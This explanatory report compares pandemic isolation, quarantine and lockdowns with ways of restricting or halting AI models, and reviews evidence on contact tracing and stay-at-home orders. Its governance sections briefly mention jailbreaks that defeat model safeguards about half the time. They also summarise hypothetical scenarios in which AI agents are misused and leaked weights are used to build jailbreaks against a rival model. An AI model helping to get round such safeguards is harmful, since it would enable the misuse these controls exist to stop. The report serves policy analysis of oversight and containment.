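# Stay-at-home orders, quarantine and the halting of AI: whether a pandemic distinction carries over

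## What is the difference between a stay-at-home order and a quarantine, and what would each be for AI?

Stay-at-home orders and quarantines are public-health measures that limit the spread of infectious disease by keeping people apart. A stay-at-home order, informally called a lockdown, keeps a whole population at home except for listed essential activities. A quarantine separates only people who may have been exposed to the infection but do not appear ill. Governments used both widely during the Covid-19 pandemic, and people soon began to use the two terms interchangeably in everyday speech.

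A similar choice comes up in AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and agreements that control how people build and use AI. A government or company that fears harm from a powerful AI system can stop that one system, or cut off the one customer who misuses it, and leave everything else running. It can also stop every system of the same general kind, including those in which no one has found a fault. One argument for a general stop is based on a comparison with the lockdowns of early 2020. That comparison is easier to understand with exact definitions of the public-health measures, because everyday usage hides the features that matter.

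### Isolation, quarantine and the stay-at-home order

Isolation separates people who are sick with a contagious disease from people who are not. Quarantine restricts people who have been exposed to the disease, to see whether they become sick. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in *What is the difference between isolation and quarantine?* that these people may have the disease without showing symptoms.

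US federal law ties both measures to evidence about a particular person or group. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interstate Quarantine* (2000), health officials need "specific articulable facts" that point to exposure, such as contact with an infected person or a contaminated environment. The order must be in writing, identify the person or group, and explain the factual basis for the officials' belief. Within 72 hours, an official who did not issue the order must reconsider it and assess whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

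Officials may isolate someone without a positive test if a medical examination gives reason to believe that the person is infected. If the results are inconclusive or unavailable, they may still impose quarantine or choose "conditional release", which means supervision by home visit, telephone or electronic monitoring. They also decide on exceptions case by case. Someone under a federal order who wants to travel to another state applies for a written permit, giving the reason for the trip, the means of transport and the precautions, and the authorities answer within five business days.

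Quarantine can still reach many people. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease from a virus closely related to the Covid-19 virus, Toronto's health department investigated 2,132 potential cases and identified 23,103 contacts for quarantine, according to Wilder-Smith, Chiew and Lee (2020), in *Can we contain the COVID-19 outbreak with the same measures*. That is about eleven contacts for every potential case, but each contact was identified through a link to one.

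A stay-at-home order requires no such link. The State of California's *Executive Order N-33-20* (2020), issued on 19 March 2020, directed everyone living in the state to stay home until further notice. The governor had evidence that the virus was spreading in California and needed none about any individual resident. A week later, England adopted *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020* (2020), under which "no person may leave the place where they are living without reasonable excuse". This rule applied to everyone except homeless people.

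Much of the effect of a stay-at-home order depends on its exemptions, which California and England defined differently. California exempted workers by sector, using a federal list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and let people out for necessities such as food, prescriptions and health care. England listed 13 examples of a reasonable excuse for leaving home, including exercise, medical help, giving blood, attending a close relative's funeral and moving house. For work, the English test was whether a person could reasonably do the job from home, whatever the industry. Both governments based exemptions on what people were going out to do, so a resident who could prove she was uninfected gained no extra freedom under either order.

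In practice, a large quarantine can be hard to distinguish from a small lockdown. US federal rules let officials quarantine a group and post the order in a public place if serving it on each member would be impracticable. Wilder-Smith and colleagues call China's measures of January 2020 the largest quarantine in history, although the lockdown covered more than 60 million residents of more than 20 cities regardless of whom they had met. Their more exact term for this is community-wide containment, which officials may use once they can no longer identify all infectious people and their contacts. A government can also combine a lockdown with the quarantine of contacts, as China did. By 30 January, its health workers had traced 113,579 close contacts and had 102,427 people under medical observation.

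### Models, copies and safeguards

The AI systems at issue are mostly general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model consists of a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a computer program adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes months and a great deal of specialised hardware. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run many identical copies at once. A flaw in the weights is therefore present in every copy from the start, unlike an infection, which reaches people one at a time.

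Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private and sell hosted access. The models run on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers reach them through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Whoever controls this access can refuse a request, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then run or alter these open-weight models on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies.

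For this reason, much of what follows applies only to hosted models. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early catalogue of ways to restrict a model after release and still the fullest, excludes open-source models because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there. This gap matters because open-weight models are not all weak or obsolete. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. The report's 2026 edition also found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace, a finding that IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights.

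Developers safeguard hosted models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, adding safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that block or divert such requests), and monitoring use after release. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what these safeguards should block. The November 2025 update reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time.

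A model can also become dangerous after release without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that users and researchers keep finding ways to get more from an existing model, for instance by connecting it to outside tools or building it into an agent, a program that pursues a task through many steps with little supervision. A model may therefore be capable of more than it was when it passed its checks.

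Halting deployment is different from halting development. Deployment means making a trained model available for use, whether inside a company or to customers. Development is the work that produces the next model. A company can withdraw a model from every customer while still training its successor, or stop all training and keep selling the models it has. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on a slowdown, which Atlantic Council experts assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

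### AI halts from the narrowest to the broadest

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, borrowed their approach from cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins. They sort the available restrictions into five categories: limits on users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, limits on use cases, and shutdown. Their toolkit covers hosted models after deployment, so it doesn't include withholding a model from release or halting a whole class of models. The table places their categories within a wider range of restrictions.

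| Halt | What stops | What carries on | Category in O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a user | One person's or group's access | The model, for everyone else | User-based restrictions |
| Block a capability or use | One kind of output, feature or application | The rest of the model | Capability or feature restrictions; use case restrictions |
| Withdraw or roll back a model | All access to one model or version | Other models, often including its predecessor | Shutdown |
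| Hold a model back before release | Access to a new model | Models already on the market | None |
| Halt a class | Every system that meets a general definition | Exempt uses, and systems outside the definition | None |

Banning a user comes closest to isolation, because the company blocks an account or internet address based on something it knows about that user. The toolkit allows bans for past misuse and for misuse the company only anticipates, and the second kind looks more like quarantine. Both require the company to know who its users are, which is easier with paying customers than with people who reach the model through somebody else's application.

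Blocking a capability has no close medical counterpart, though a face mask is perhaps the nearest, since health officials cannot switch off a person's ability to infect others without affecting anything else. Developers can filter outputs that look like malware or the genetic sequence of a virus, stop customers from retraining the model for their own purposes, or prevent it from using outside tools. Some of these blocks are weaker than they seem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the common method of training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

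Limits on how often customers can use a model slow it down without stopping it, and one of the paper's invented scenarios shows that such a limit can closely resemble a stay-at-home order. A company raises the number of requests that customers may send each hour. Builders of AI agents find that their tools finally work, and unknown people use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company does not yet know who is responsible, so it restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance because safety depends on them, such as emergency services and energy firms. Over several months it identifies the culprits, restricts them, and lifts the general limit. The company thus moves from a general restriction with essential exemptions to a selective one, all within a single model.

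Withdrawing a model is selective among models, because only the flagged system is removed, but general among users, because careful customers lose access along with careless ones. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is an example. A company can avoid restricting every user only if it has partition, the ability to apply a restriction to some users or uses of a model and not to others.

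Withdrawing a model can mean removing it from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying it, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve. A milder option is rollback, which returns customers to an earlier version. The chipmaker Nvidia's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for rollback or discontinuation if significant misuse risks emerge once a model is in use. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), companies have already revoked or restricted access to models after comparatively minor incidents.

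Quarantine in the strict sense would apply to a model that shares a source of danger with a flagged model but has caused no harm itself. A second scenario in O'Brien and colleagues is close to this. One company's model weights leak, and attackers use that model to develop jailbreaks against a rival's. The rival withdraws its model entirely. It rejects an exemption for approved customers because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Companies and regulators then meet to decide whether other models, so far unaffected, should also be withdrawn or replaced with weaker versions, since the same attacks might work on them.

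Holding a model back before release resembles the oldest kind of quarantine. In 1377 the city-state of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to refuse entry to travellers from plague areas, whether or not they seemed ill, until they had spent 30 days in isolation. A developer that withholds a new model likewise acts before public use has revealed any harm, though it may have test results and may keep using the model internally.

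The class-wide halt is the counterpart of the stay-at-home order. It covers every system that meets a general definition, such as all models above a certain level of capability or training compute, and requires no finding against any one of them. Like a stay-at-home order, it could include exemptions for essential uses, and it could apply to deployment, development, or both. The 2023 toolkit includes no such measure, since its "moratorium" only keeps a withdrawn model off the market pending review.

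Preparation is patchy even for the narrower halts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, describes a sequence of slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and, under catastrophic conditions, shutting down an entire platform. It found four vendors offering parts of this sequence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists standard playbooks for decisions such as when to revoke access or roll back a model among the work the field still has to do.

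### The argument for an "AI lockdown"

The argument that applies pandemic reasoning to AI is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and alignment techniques. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and alignment techniques are the methods for making such systems act as people intend. The argument has five premises.

1. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, testing was so limited that nobody could determine who was infected.
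2. While that was so, a general lockdown was a rational response, because avoiding contact with everyone was the safest option.
3. Testing and contact tracing later made it possible for infected people and their contacts to isolate, which was smarter and less costly than a blanket lockdown.
4. AI is still at the stage before tests. There is great uncertainty about its risks and capabilities, and about which alignment techniques would be useful.
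5. A halt would cost a great deal, possibly more than the lockdowns did, since it would delay the benefits of AGI. But society paid a large economic price to avert Covid deaths, and averting an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future, is worth far more.

The conclusion is that progress on AI should halt until people understand it better and have better alignment techniques.

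The halt would apply to "progress", meaning the development of AI, so models already in use could stay in use. Lifting it would depend on both better understanding and better alignment techniques. Better understanding would serve as a Covid test does, by distinguishing dangerous systems from safe ones, while better alignment techniques would be closer to a vaccine, because they would make systems safe in the first place. The argument doesn't specify how a halt would work in practice or who would impose it.

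## When is it enough to isolate the people known to be infected or exposed?

The argument for an AI lockdown assumes that isolating infected people and their contacts can replace a lockdown once tests are available. Isolation can be enough for some diseases, even without a laboratory test, but even well-organised isolation can't replace a lockdown when infected people pass the disease on before anyone has a reason to isolate them. Whether it is enough depends mostly on how many people each case infects and how many of those infections happen before the case is detected.

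### The threshold for isolation

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolating these people is enough, a year after the SARS epidemic. Their model uses two curves that start at the moment a person is infected. One gives the person's infectiousness over time, and the other gives the probability that symptoms have not yet appeared. The area under the infectiousness curve is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. An outbreak can grow only if R0 is above 1. Together the curves also give θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people whose symptoms have not started or never will.

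Suppose that health officials isolate people as soon as they fall ill. This does nothing about the share θ, which has already happened or comes from people who never look ill. It acts only on the remaining share, 1 − θ, and removes a fraction ε (epsilon) of it. The value of ε is the efficacy of isolation, which can mean the proportion of ill people who isolate or the degree to which isolation makes them less infectious. The reproduction number then falls to:

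R = R0 × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

The outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. If isolation is perfect, ε equals 1 and the formula reduces to R0 × θ, so control requires θ to be less than 1/R0. This means the average case must infect fewer than one other person before symptoms appear. Better isolation wards or stricter enforcement cannot change this requirement. If θ is too high, Fraser and colleagues would add contact tracing, and if that also falls short, further measures such as restrictions on movement.

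Suppose a disease has an R0 of 3, isolation is 90% effective, and 10% of transmission happens without symptoms. R is then 3 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.9], or 0.57, so the outbreak dies out while healthy people go about their lives. Isolation that is only 75% effective would still bring R to just under 1.

If θ is 45% and everything else is unchanged, R is 3 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.55], or about 1.5, and the outbreak grows. Even perfect isolation would only lower R to 1.35. With the imperfect isolation assumed here, the whole population would have to cut its contacts by about 34% to bring R down to 1, assuming that infections fall in proportion to contacts. With no isolation, the necessary cut would be 67%. Isolation can therefore partly replace general restrictions. In this example, it roughly halves the cut in contacts needed but cannot eliminate it.

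Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four viral infections. The fourth column of the table gives 1/R0, the highest θ at which perfect isolation would work.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Limit on θ (1/R0) | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | 25–50% | Effective isolation of ill people is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | Below 20% | 10–25% | Isolation works if officials also trace contacts |
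| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | About 5% at the highest R0 | Very hard to control, even with 90% quarantine and tracing |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | 20% at the highest R0 | Isolation and tracing would have done little early on |

HIV spreads less readily than smallpox in these estimates, but targeted measures are much less effective against it because people carry it for years without symptoms. Covid-19 also exceeds the limit. Ng, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Estimated Effectiveness of Case-Based and Population-Based Interventions on COVID-19 Containment*, estimated from cases in Taiwan that 55% of transmission happened before symptoms. They took R0 to be 2.5, which puts the limit at 40%.

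The model describes the early stage of an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, and assumes that every susceptible person is equally likely to catch the disease. Its basic version also assumes that officials isolate people as soon as symptoms appear. But in Hong Kong, SARS patients were still waiting two days or more to enter hospital late in the outbreak. Fraser and colleagues account for such delays by counting all transmission before isolation towards θ, so slow isolation has the same effect as a disease that spreads more without symptoms.

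Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021), in *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, derived the same limit in that broader form. The share of transmission that happens before isolation must be below 1/R0, whether officials find people through symptoms or through tracing. A test that detects infection early can lower that share, so testing does make targeted measures more powerful, as claimed in the argument for an AI lockdown. But officials can learn how much a disease spreads without symptoms before they have mass testing. Fraser and colleagues point out that contact tracing among the first few hundred cases is enough, in principle, to estimate both R0 and θ.

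### What contact tracing adds

Contact tracers ask people known to be infected whom they have met, and quarantine those contacts before they fall ill. Tracing can therefore prevent some of the transmission that isolation comes too late to stop. Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, place contact tracing between measures aimed only at observed cases, which use resources efficiently but often fail, and measures aimed at everybody, which are the most likely to work but cost the most.

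At best, tracers reach infected contacts before they become infectious, and the reproduction number falls by the share they reach. In the example above, perfect isolation left each case infecting 1.35 others, so tracers would have to reach at least 26% of those people before they became infectious to bring that number below one. A 26% cut in everyone's contacts would have the same effect on the outbreak, but tracing puts the burden only on people with a link to a case.

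Reaching people in time is difficult when little time passes between one infection and the next (a short generation time). By the time a patient develops symptoms, sees a doctor and names his contacts, those contacts may already have infected others. Klinkenberg and colleagues compared diseases, assuming that each case infects 1.5 people before detection. Tracing for SARS and smallpox still worked with some delay. Tracing for influenza barely worked even without delay, and it failed once each step took a tenth of the average time to detection, or about half a day on their figures.

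Tracers can also work backwards to find the person who infected a known case, then look for others that person infected. This is useful when a few people cause a large share of infections. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* (Bradshaw, Alley and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which forward tracing lowered the reproduction number by at most 0.24 compared with no tracing. Tracing in both directions doubled the reduction, and looking back six days before symptoms instead of two lowered the number by up to another 0.42. Even so, no tracing strategy controlled more than 10% of simulated outbreaks once R0 reached 3.25.

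Some models from early in the pandemic gave far more optimistic predictions. Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read (2020), in *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, predicted that with effective tracing, fewer than one case in six would cause infections that tracers missed. According to a review by Girum, Lentiro and colleagues (2020), *Global strategies and effectiveness for COVID-19 prevention through contact tracing, screening, quarantine, and isolation*, tracing in the Keeling model cut the reproduction number from 3.11 to 0.21, provided that tracers worked quickly. Tracers would also have to find an average of 36 people for every new case, or 36,000 people a day at 1,000 new cases a day.

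Tracing therefore works best while an outbreak is small. Scarabel and colleagues found that when capacity is limited, even a temporary interruption can cause a permanent loss of control, because cases multiply during the gap and the restored service can no longer keep up. They also concluded that diagnosis and tracing for Covid-19 had to be almost perfect in speed and coverage unless other measures reduced transmission in the community.

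### What the simple rule leaves out

Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, call the rule based on R0 and θ a useful rule of thumb but describe factors it omits. Two diseases with the same R0 and θ can need very different responses if one spreads in days and the other over years. The type of symptoms matters as well as their timing, because people are more likely to notice and report a distinctive rash than a mild cough. A country with fewer tests or isolation rooms may be unable to control an outbreak that another country could. The pathogen can also change, as it did when the Alpha variant of the Covid-19 virus caused a surge in the UK that required stringent general measures.

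Even θ can mislead officials who track it during an outbreak. When more ill people isolate, people without symptoms cause a larger share of the remaining infections, so a rising θ can be a sign that isolation is working.

A more basic problem is that people mean different things when they call an outbreak "under control". Thompson and colleagues give three example definitions:

- **Local elimination.** Transmission stops altogether within a defined area. Australia and New Zealand pursued this for Covid-19, and health authorities have pursued it for Ebola outbreaks in sub-Saharan Africa.
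- **No epidemic growth.** Public-health measures keep the reproduction number below 1. This was the UK's aim for mpox in 2022–2023, when elimination was out of reach in the time available.
- **Manageable impact.** Severe cases stay below a set threshold. Many governments used lockdowns for this purpose, to protect their health services from Covid-19.

The condition θ < 1/R0 is a test of whether perfect isolation can stop an epidemic from growing. A tracing programme that only slows an outbreak fails that test, but it may still keep the impact manageable if it delays the peak until a vaccine arrives. Similarly, a government aiming for elimination may keep general restrictions in place long after the reproduction number has fallen below 1.

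### SARS: many people in quarantine, few cases among them

SARS was close to an ideal candidate for targeted measures, and health authorities contained it in 2003, but they quarantined many uninfected people in the process. Cetron and Simone (2004) report in *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* that Taiwan quarantined 50,319 close contacts of patients, of whom 112, or about one in 450, turned out to be suspected or probable cases. Among 80,813 travellers from affected areas, Taiwan found 21 cases, or about one in 3,850.

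The yield looks even lower when only laboratory-confirmed cases are counted. Hsieh, King and colleagues (2005), in *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan*, counted 24 confirmed cases among 151,460 quarantined people, or one in about 6,300. None of the 24 came from the traveller programme. The yield was much higher among household contacts in home quarantine in Hong Kong, where 2.7%, or one in 37, developed SARS. It was far lower for fever checks, which were done whether or not a person had a link to a patient. Beijing screened almost 14 million travellers and identified 12 probable cases.

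Quarantine can still be useful when its yield is low. On the available evidence, people with SARS infected others only after symptoms began, so quarantine helped mainly by getting them diagnosed sooner. In Taiwan, doctors diagnosed patients who were already in quarantine an average of 1.2 days after symptoms began, compared with 2.9 days for other patients. In the model, earlier diagnosis lowers the share of transmission that occurs before isolation. But only 24 of Taiwan's 480 confirmed patients (5%) had been in quarantine.

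One patient whom tracing missed shows how much harm such a gap can do. Doctors at Taipei's Hoping Hospital reported a woman as a suspected case on 9 April 2003. She had no apparent contact with a known SARS patient, and reviewers did not reclassify her as a probable case until 25 April. By then the largest cluster of infections in Taiwan had forced the hospital to close.

Ontario's records allow a rough estimate of how many infections quarantine prevented. *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario* (Bondy, Russell and colleagues, 2009) compared 65 patients who were in quarantine when their symptoms began with 267 who were not. On average, the quarantined patients each infected 0.06 people in the community, and the others each infected 0.19. On this basis, about 7.5 people must be quarantined to prevent one infection.

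The paper's abstract describes these 7.5 as "exposed individuals", but the calculation counts only people who developed SARS. If one in 37 exposed people is infected, as in Hong Kong's households, officials would have to quarantine around 280 people to prevent one infection. The estimate of 7.5 is also very uncertain. When Bondy and colleagues used a method better suited to their small sample, the results were compatible with no benefit.

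Influenza was a harder target, as the model predicts. At the start of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, Beijing quarantined 865 close contacts during a period with 26 confirmed cases, all of them from abroad. Local infections then rose rapidly, and China's Ministry of Health ended mandatory quarantine on 8 July, according to *Was Mandatory Quarantine Necessary in China for Controlling the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic?*

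### Covid-19: Taiwan and England

Taiwan is a real case comparable to the worked example. Ng and colleagues used a transmission model and the records of 158 confirmed cases to estimate the separate effects of Taiwan's measures. Detecting and isolating cases, tracing their contacts and quarantining those contacts for 14 days would have lowered the reproduction number from 2.5 to 1.53. Population-wide measures would have lowered it to 1.30. Neither set of measures would have brought it below 1 alone, but together they lowered it to 0.85.

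Starting from 1.53, a general cut in transmission of about 35% is needed to stop growth, almost the same as in the example. Taiwan's population measures, which were masks, hygiene and physical distancing, achieved a cut of about 48% if R0 was 2.5, and between 35% and 57% for values from 2 to 3. Taiwan had no strict lockdown and did not close its schools, though it quarantined arrivals at the border, which kept imported infections low. By the end of February 2021 it had confirmed 955 cases in a population of 23.6 million, only 77 of them acquired locally. A disease above the threshold therefore requires some general restriction, which may be much milder than a stay-at-home order.

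Most of the benefit from Taiwan's targeted measures came from quarantining contacts. The length of quarantine mattered much less. Cutting it from 14 days to seven would have raised the reproduction number only from 1.53 to 1.61. These estimates assume a very good system that detects 95% of cases and identifies 90% of contacts.

England's system was much weaker, and a data failure in September 2020 allowed researchers to study it. The failure delayed the transfer of 15,861 positive results to the contact-tracing service, although patients received their results as usual. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared these cases with unaffected ones from the same days. Tracing took six days to complete for the delayed cases, instead of three.

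A model published soon after the failure had suggested that it led to up to a third more infections and 30–40% more deaths. Findlater and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They looked mainly at the contacts of people whom the original patients had infected. Of the contacts outside the household, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. Overall infection rates, hospital admissions and deaths did not clearly differ between the groups.

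This is the best direct evidence on English contact tracing, but it compares a slow service with an even slower one. Even in the unaffected group, the service completed tracing for only 58% of the original patients' contacts, against 51% in the delayed group. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well a fast and thorough system would work. A review of British measures, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, rated the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive. All 12 modelling studies it examined found a modest benefit from a well-run system that people complied with, but the one natural experiment did not support that finding.

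*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, found strong evidence from models that prompt and thorough tracing with effective quarantine could stop the disease. These models mostly show what tracing could do if people behaved as assumed. Real-world studies also linked tracing to better control, but the reviewers rated that evidence as very low certainty.

### Adherence and the burden of quarantine

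Many people in the UK did not fully follow the rules on testing and isolation. Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, analysed 37 surveys with 74,699 responses from March 2020 to January 2021. Only about half of respondents could identify the main symptoms of Covid-19. Among those who had recently had such symptoms, 18% said they had requested a test and about 42.5% said they had stayed at home for the whole required period. While 79% said they would share details of their contacts with tracers, a quarter of people who tested positive named none, according to official figures.

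These are self-reports, and some respondents probably knew they had only an ordinary cold. People who had tested positive may also have complied better, but the surveys included too few of them to check. Not every breach was dangerous, either. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* cites interviews with people who went out for exercise but kept away from others. The true efficacy of isolation was therefore probably higher than 42.5% among people who knew they were ill.

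Still, the formula shows that poor adherence can turn a disease that targeted measures could control into one that calls for general restrictions. With an R0 of 3 and isolation that is 42.5% effective, even the disease with a θ of 10% would spread, with a reproduction number of about 1.85. With a θ of 45%, the whole population would have to cut its contacts by about 56%, compared with 34% when isolation is 90% effective.

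Smith and colleagues found lower adherence among people in financial hardship, people with a dependent child and people who worked in key sectors. The surveys cannot prove that hardship lowered adherence, but someone who loses wages by staying at home has an obvious reason to go to work.

Several governments tried to reduce this burden during SARS. Singapore paid an allowance to self-employed people in quarantine and to businesses with affected employees. Toronto provided food, thermometers, financial help and psychological support, and had to issue only 27 enforcement orders for about 30,000 people. In Taiwan, public health nurses brought three meals a day and sometimes did the laundry or looked after pets. Support probably helped people comply, though fear of SARS may have helped as much. Thompson and colleagues note that people have more reason to comply when a disease seems severe.

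Quarantine can do harm even when the authorities run it well. Hawryluck, Gold and colleagues (2004), in *SARS Control and Psychological Effects of Quarantine, Toronto, Canada*, warn of heavy psychological, emotional and financial problems for some of the people confined, and recall quarantine's history of discrimination, economic hardship and rebellion. Hospital staff in Beijing had to live in designated hotels while they treated SARS patients, then spend two more weeks away from home. Nearly all the people in quarantine face these harms without being infected.

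The total burden is still much smaller than that of confining everyone. Most of the people Taiwan quarantined for SARS spent 10 to 14 days at home, for a total of between 1.5 and 2.1 million days. A stay-at-home order for all of the island's more than 20 million people would have exceeded that total on its first day, although its rules would have been less strict.

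## What did stay-at-home orders achieve, and what harm did they do?

In most studies that measured it, transmission of Covid-19 fell by about half after governments ordered people to stay at home. But governments rarely used these orders alone, and many people had begun to avoid one another before the orders took effect, so the orders themselves reduced transmission by less than that. Researchers disagree about how much less. The harm is also hard to measure, because the pandemic would have disrupted schools, hospitals and businesses to some extent whatever governments did.

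### Effects on transmission and deaths

*Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19* (Murphy, Lim and colleagues, 2023), written for a report by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, reviewed 338 studies of nine distancing measures. Of the 151 studies on stay-at-home orders, 119 found a substantial benefit, meaning a lower reproduction number (R), fewer infections or fewer deaths. Most estimates of the fall in R were around 50%, but the full range was 6% to 81%. Sixteen studies found a reduction in deaths, and nine found no significant link.

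Some of the main estimates in the review show where this range comes from.

| Measure | Place and time | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown with a ban on all gatherings and closure of non-essential businesses | Seven European countries, two waves | R down 52% |
| Stay-at-home orders in some states | United States, 2020 | R down 51% |
| Stay-at-home order on top of school closures, business closures and limits on gatherings | Several countries, early 2020 | R down 13% (range 5–31%) |
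| Lockdown in the state of Victoria | Australia, 2020–2021 | New infections down 12% after two weeks |
| Stay-at-home orders | 210 countries, early 2020 | New infections down 11% |

No place in the review had only one distancing measure in force during the study period. The 52% estimate is therefore for the combined effect of several measures, while the 13% estimate is for the order's additional effect once schools and businesses had closed. Whether a 13% cut is enough to make an outbreak shrink depends on how far other measures have already lowered R. The order would reduce an R of 1.1 to 0.96, and the outbreak would shrink, but it would reduce an R of 1.5 only to 1.3, and infections would keep rising.

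Paul, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Royal Society report*, argue that this evidence is too weak to support the Royal Society's conclusion that the measures worked. They point out that Murphy and colleagues rated 334 of the 338 studies low or very low quality, and none high. One study received a moderate rating for its finding that limits on gatherings had an effect, but a low rating for its finding that stay-at-home orders had none.

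The ratings partly reflect the scale, which starts every observational study at "low". Governments did not assign lockdowns at random, so nearly all research on them is observational. A low rating means that the true effect may be larger or smaller than the estimate.

Paul and colleagues prefer a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Herby and colleagues, who estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States reduced Covid-19 deaths by only 3.2% in the first half of 2020. *Side-Effects of Public Health Policies Against Covid-19* (Lansiaux, Tchagaspanian and colleagues, 2021) reports that Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford University found no significant benefit from stricter measures in slowing the growth of infections.

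The studies that Herby and colleagues pooled use an index of how strict each government's rules were. A government is more likely to tighten its rules when its outbreak is getting worse, so strict rules and high death counts can go together even if the rules help. For the same reason, Paul and colleagues' finding that stricter countries had more excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) from 2020 to 2022 proves little. Comparing strict rules with milder ones also leaves out whatever the milder rules achieved.

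A lockdown may delay some infections rather than prevent them. According to the Royal Society's *COVID-19*, a summary of the 2023 report, one of the most important lessons is that such measures give time to develop and manufacture drugs and vaccines. According to PHCC, a New Zealand public-health centre, New Zealand kept the virus out through most of 2020 and 2021 while it vaccinated its population, and so avoided widespread infection with the Delta variant, which was deadlier than the Omicron variant that followed. Hong Kong suppressed the virus for almost two years, but then more than 9,200 people, or 0.12% of its population, died of COVID-19 in two months of 2022. Paul and colleagues point out that few people there had immunity from an earlier infection.

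### What people did before the order

People react to an epidemic without waiting for an order. Murphy and colleagues cite two studies, one in Europe and one in the United States. Both concluded that people had already changed their behaviour substantially before the orders of early 2020, so the orders added little benefit.

England is a useful case because its government announced voluntary distancing on 16 March 2020, a week before it imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) used confirmed cases to estimate the daily growth factor, the ratio of one day's new cases to the previous day's. Before any measures it was 1.21, so cases doubled in less than four days. Under voluntary distancing it was 1.06, so they doubled every 12 days. Under lockdown it was 0.96, so they halved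 about every 17 days.

On these figures, more than half of the slowdown came in the voluntary phase, but cases began to fall only under lockdown. The government also closed schools and non-essential shops in the lockdown phase, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the stay-at-home order.

Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, reached a different conclusion using deaths. Death counts are more reliable than case counts, which depend on who gets tested, and testing was changing quickly at the time. But the average death came more than three weeks after infection, so Wood combined daily deaths with data on how long fatal infections last to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. The results suggest that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown took effect on 24 March, and that in Sweden, which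 never had a full lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later.

Wood also reran an earlier model by Flaxman and colleagues, in which R could change only when a government announced a new measure. The model therefore attributed any gradual change in behaviour to an announcement. When Wood let R change smoothly, the results again showed a decline before lockdown.

Arnold and colleagues used tests on patients and on health and care workers. The criteria for testing these groups stayed fairly stable, but the tests missed most infections. Wood's dates depend on the time from infection to death, and an error of several days could move the peak past 24 March. Later data on 24,421 hospital patients supported the durations Wood used. It is therefore plausible but not certain that voluntary measures had already caused infections to start falling in the UK's first wave.

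Even then, the order could have saved many lives by making infections fall faster. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that R in England fell from 2.8 at the start to 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown. If voluntary caution alone had held R at 0.95, new infections after ten rounds of infection would have been at 60% of their starting level, compared with 2% at an R of 0.68.

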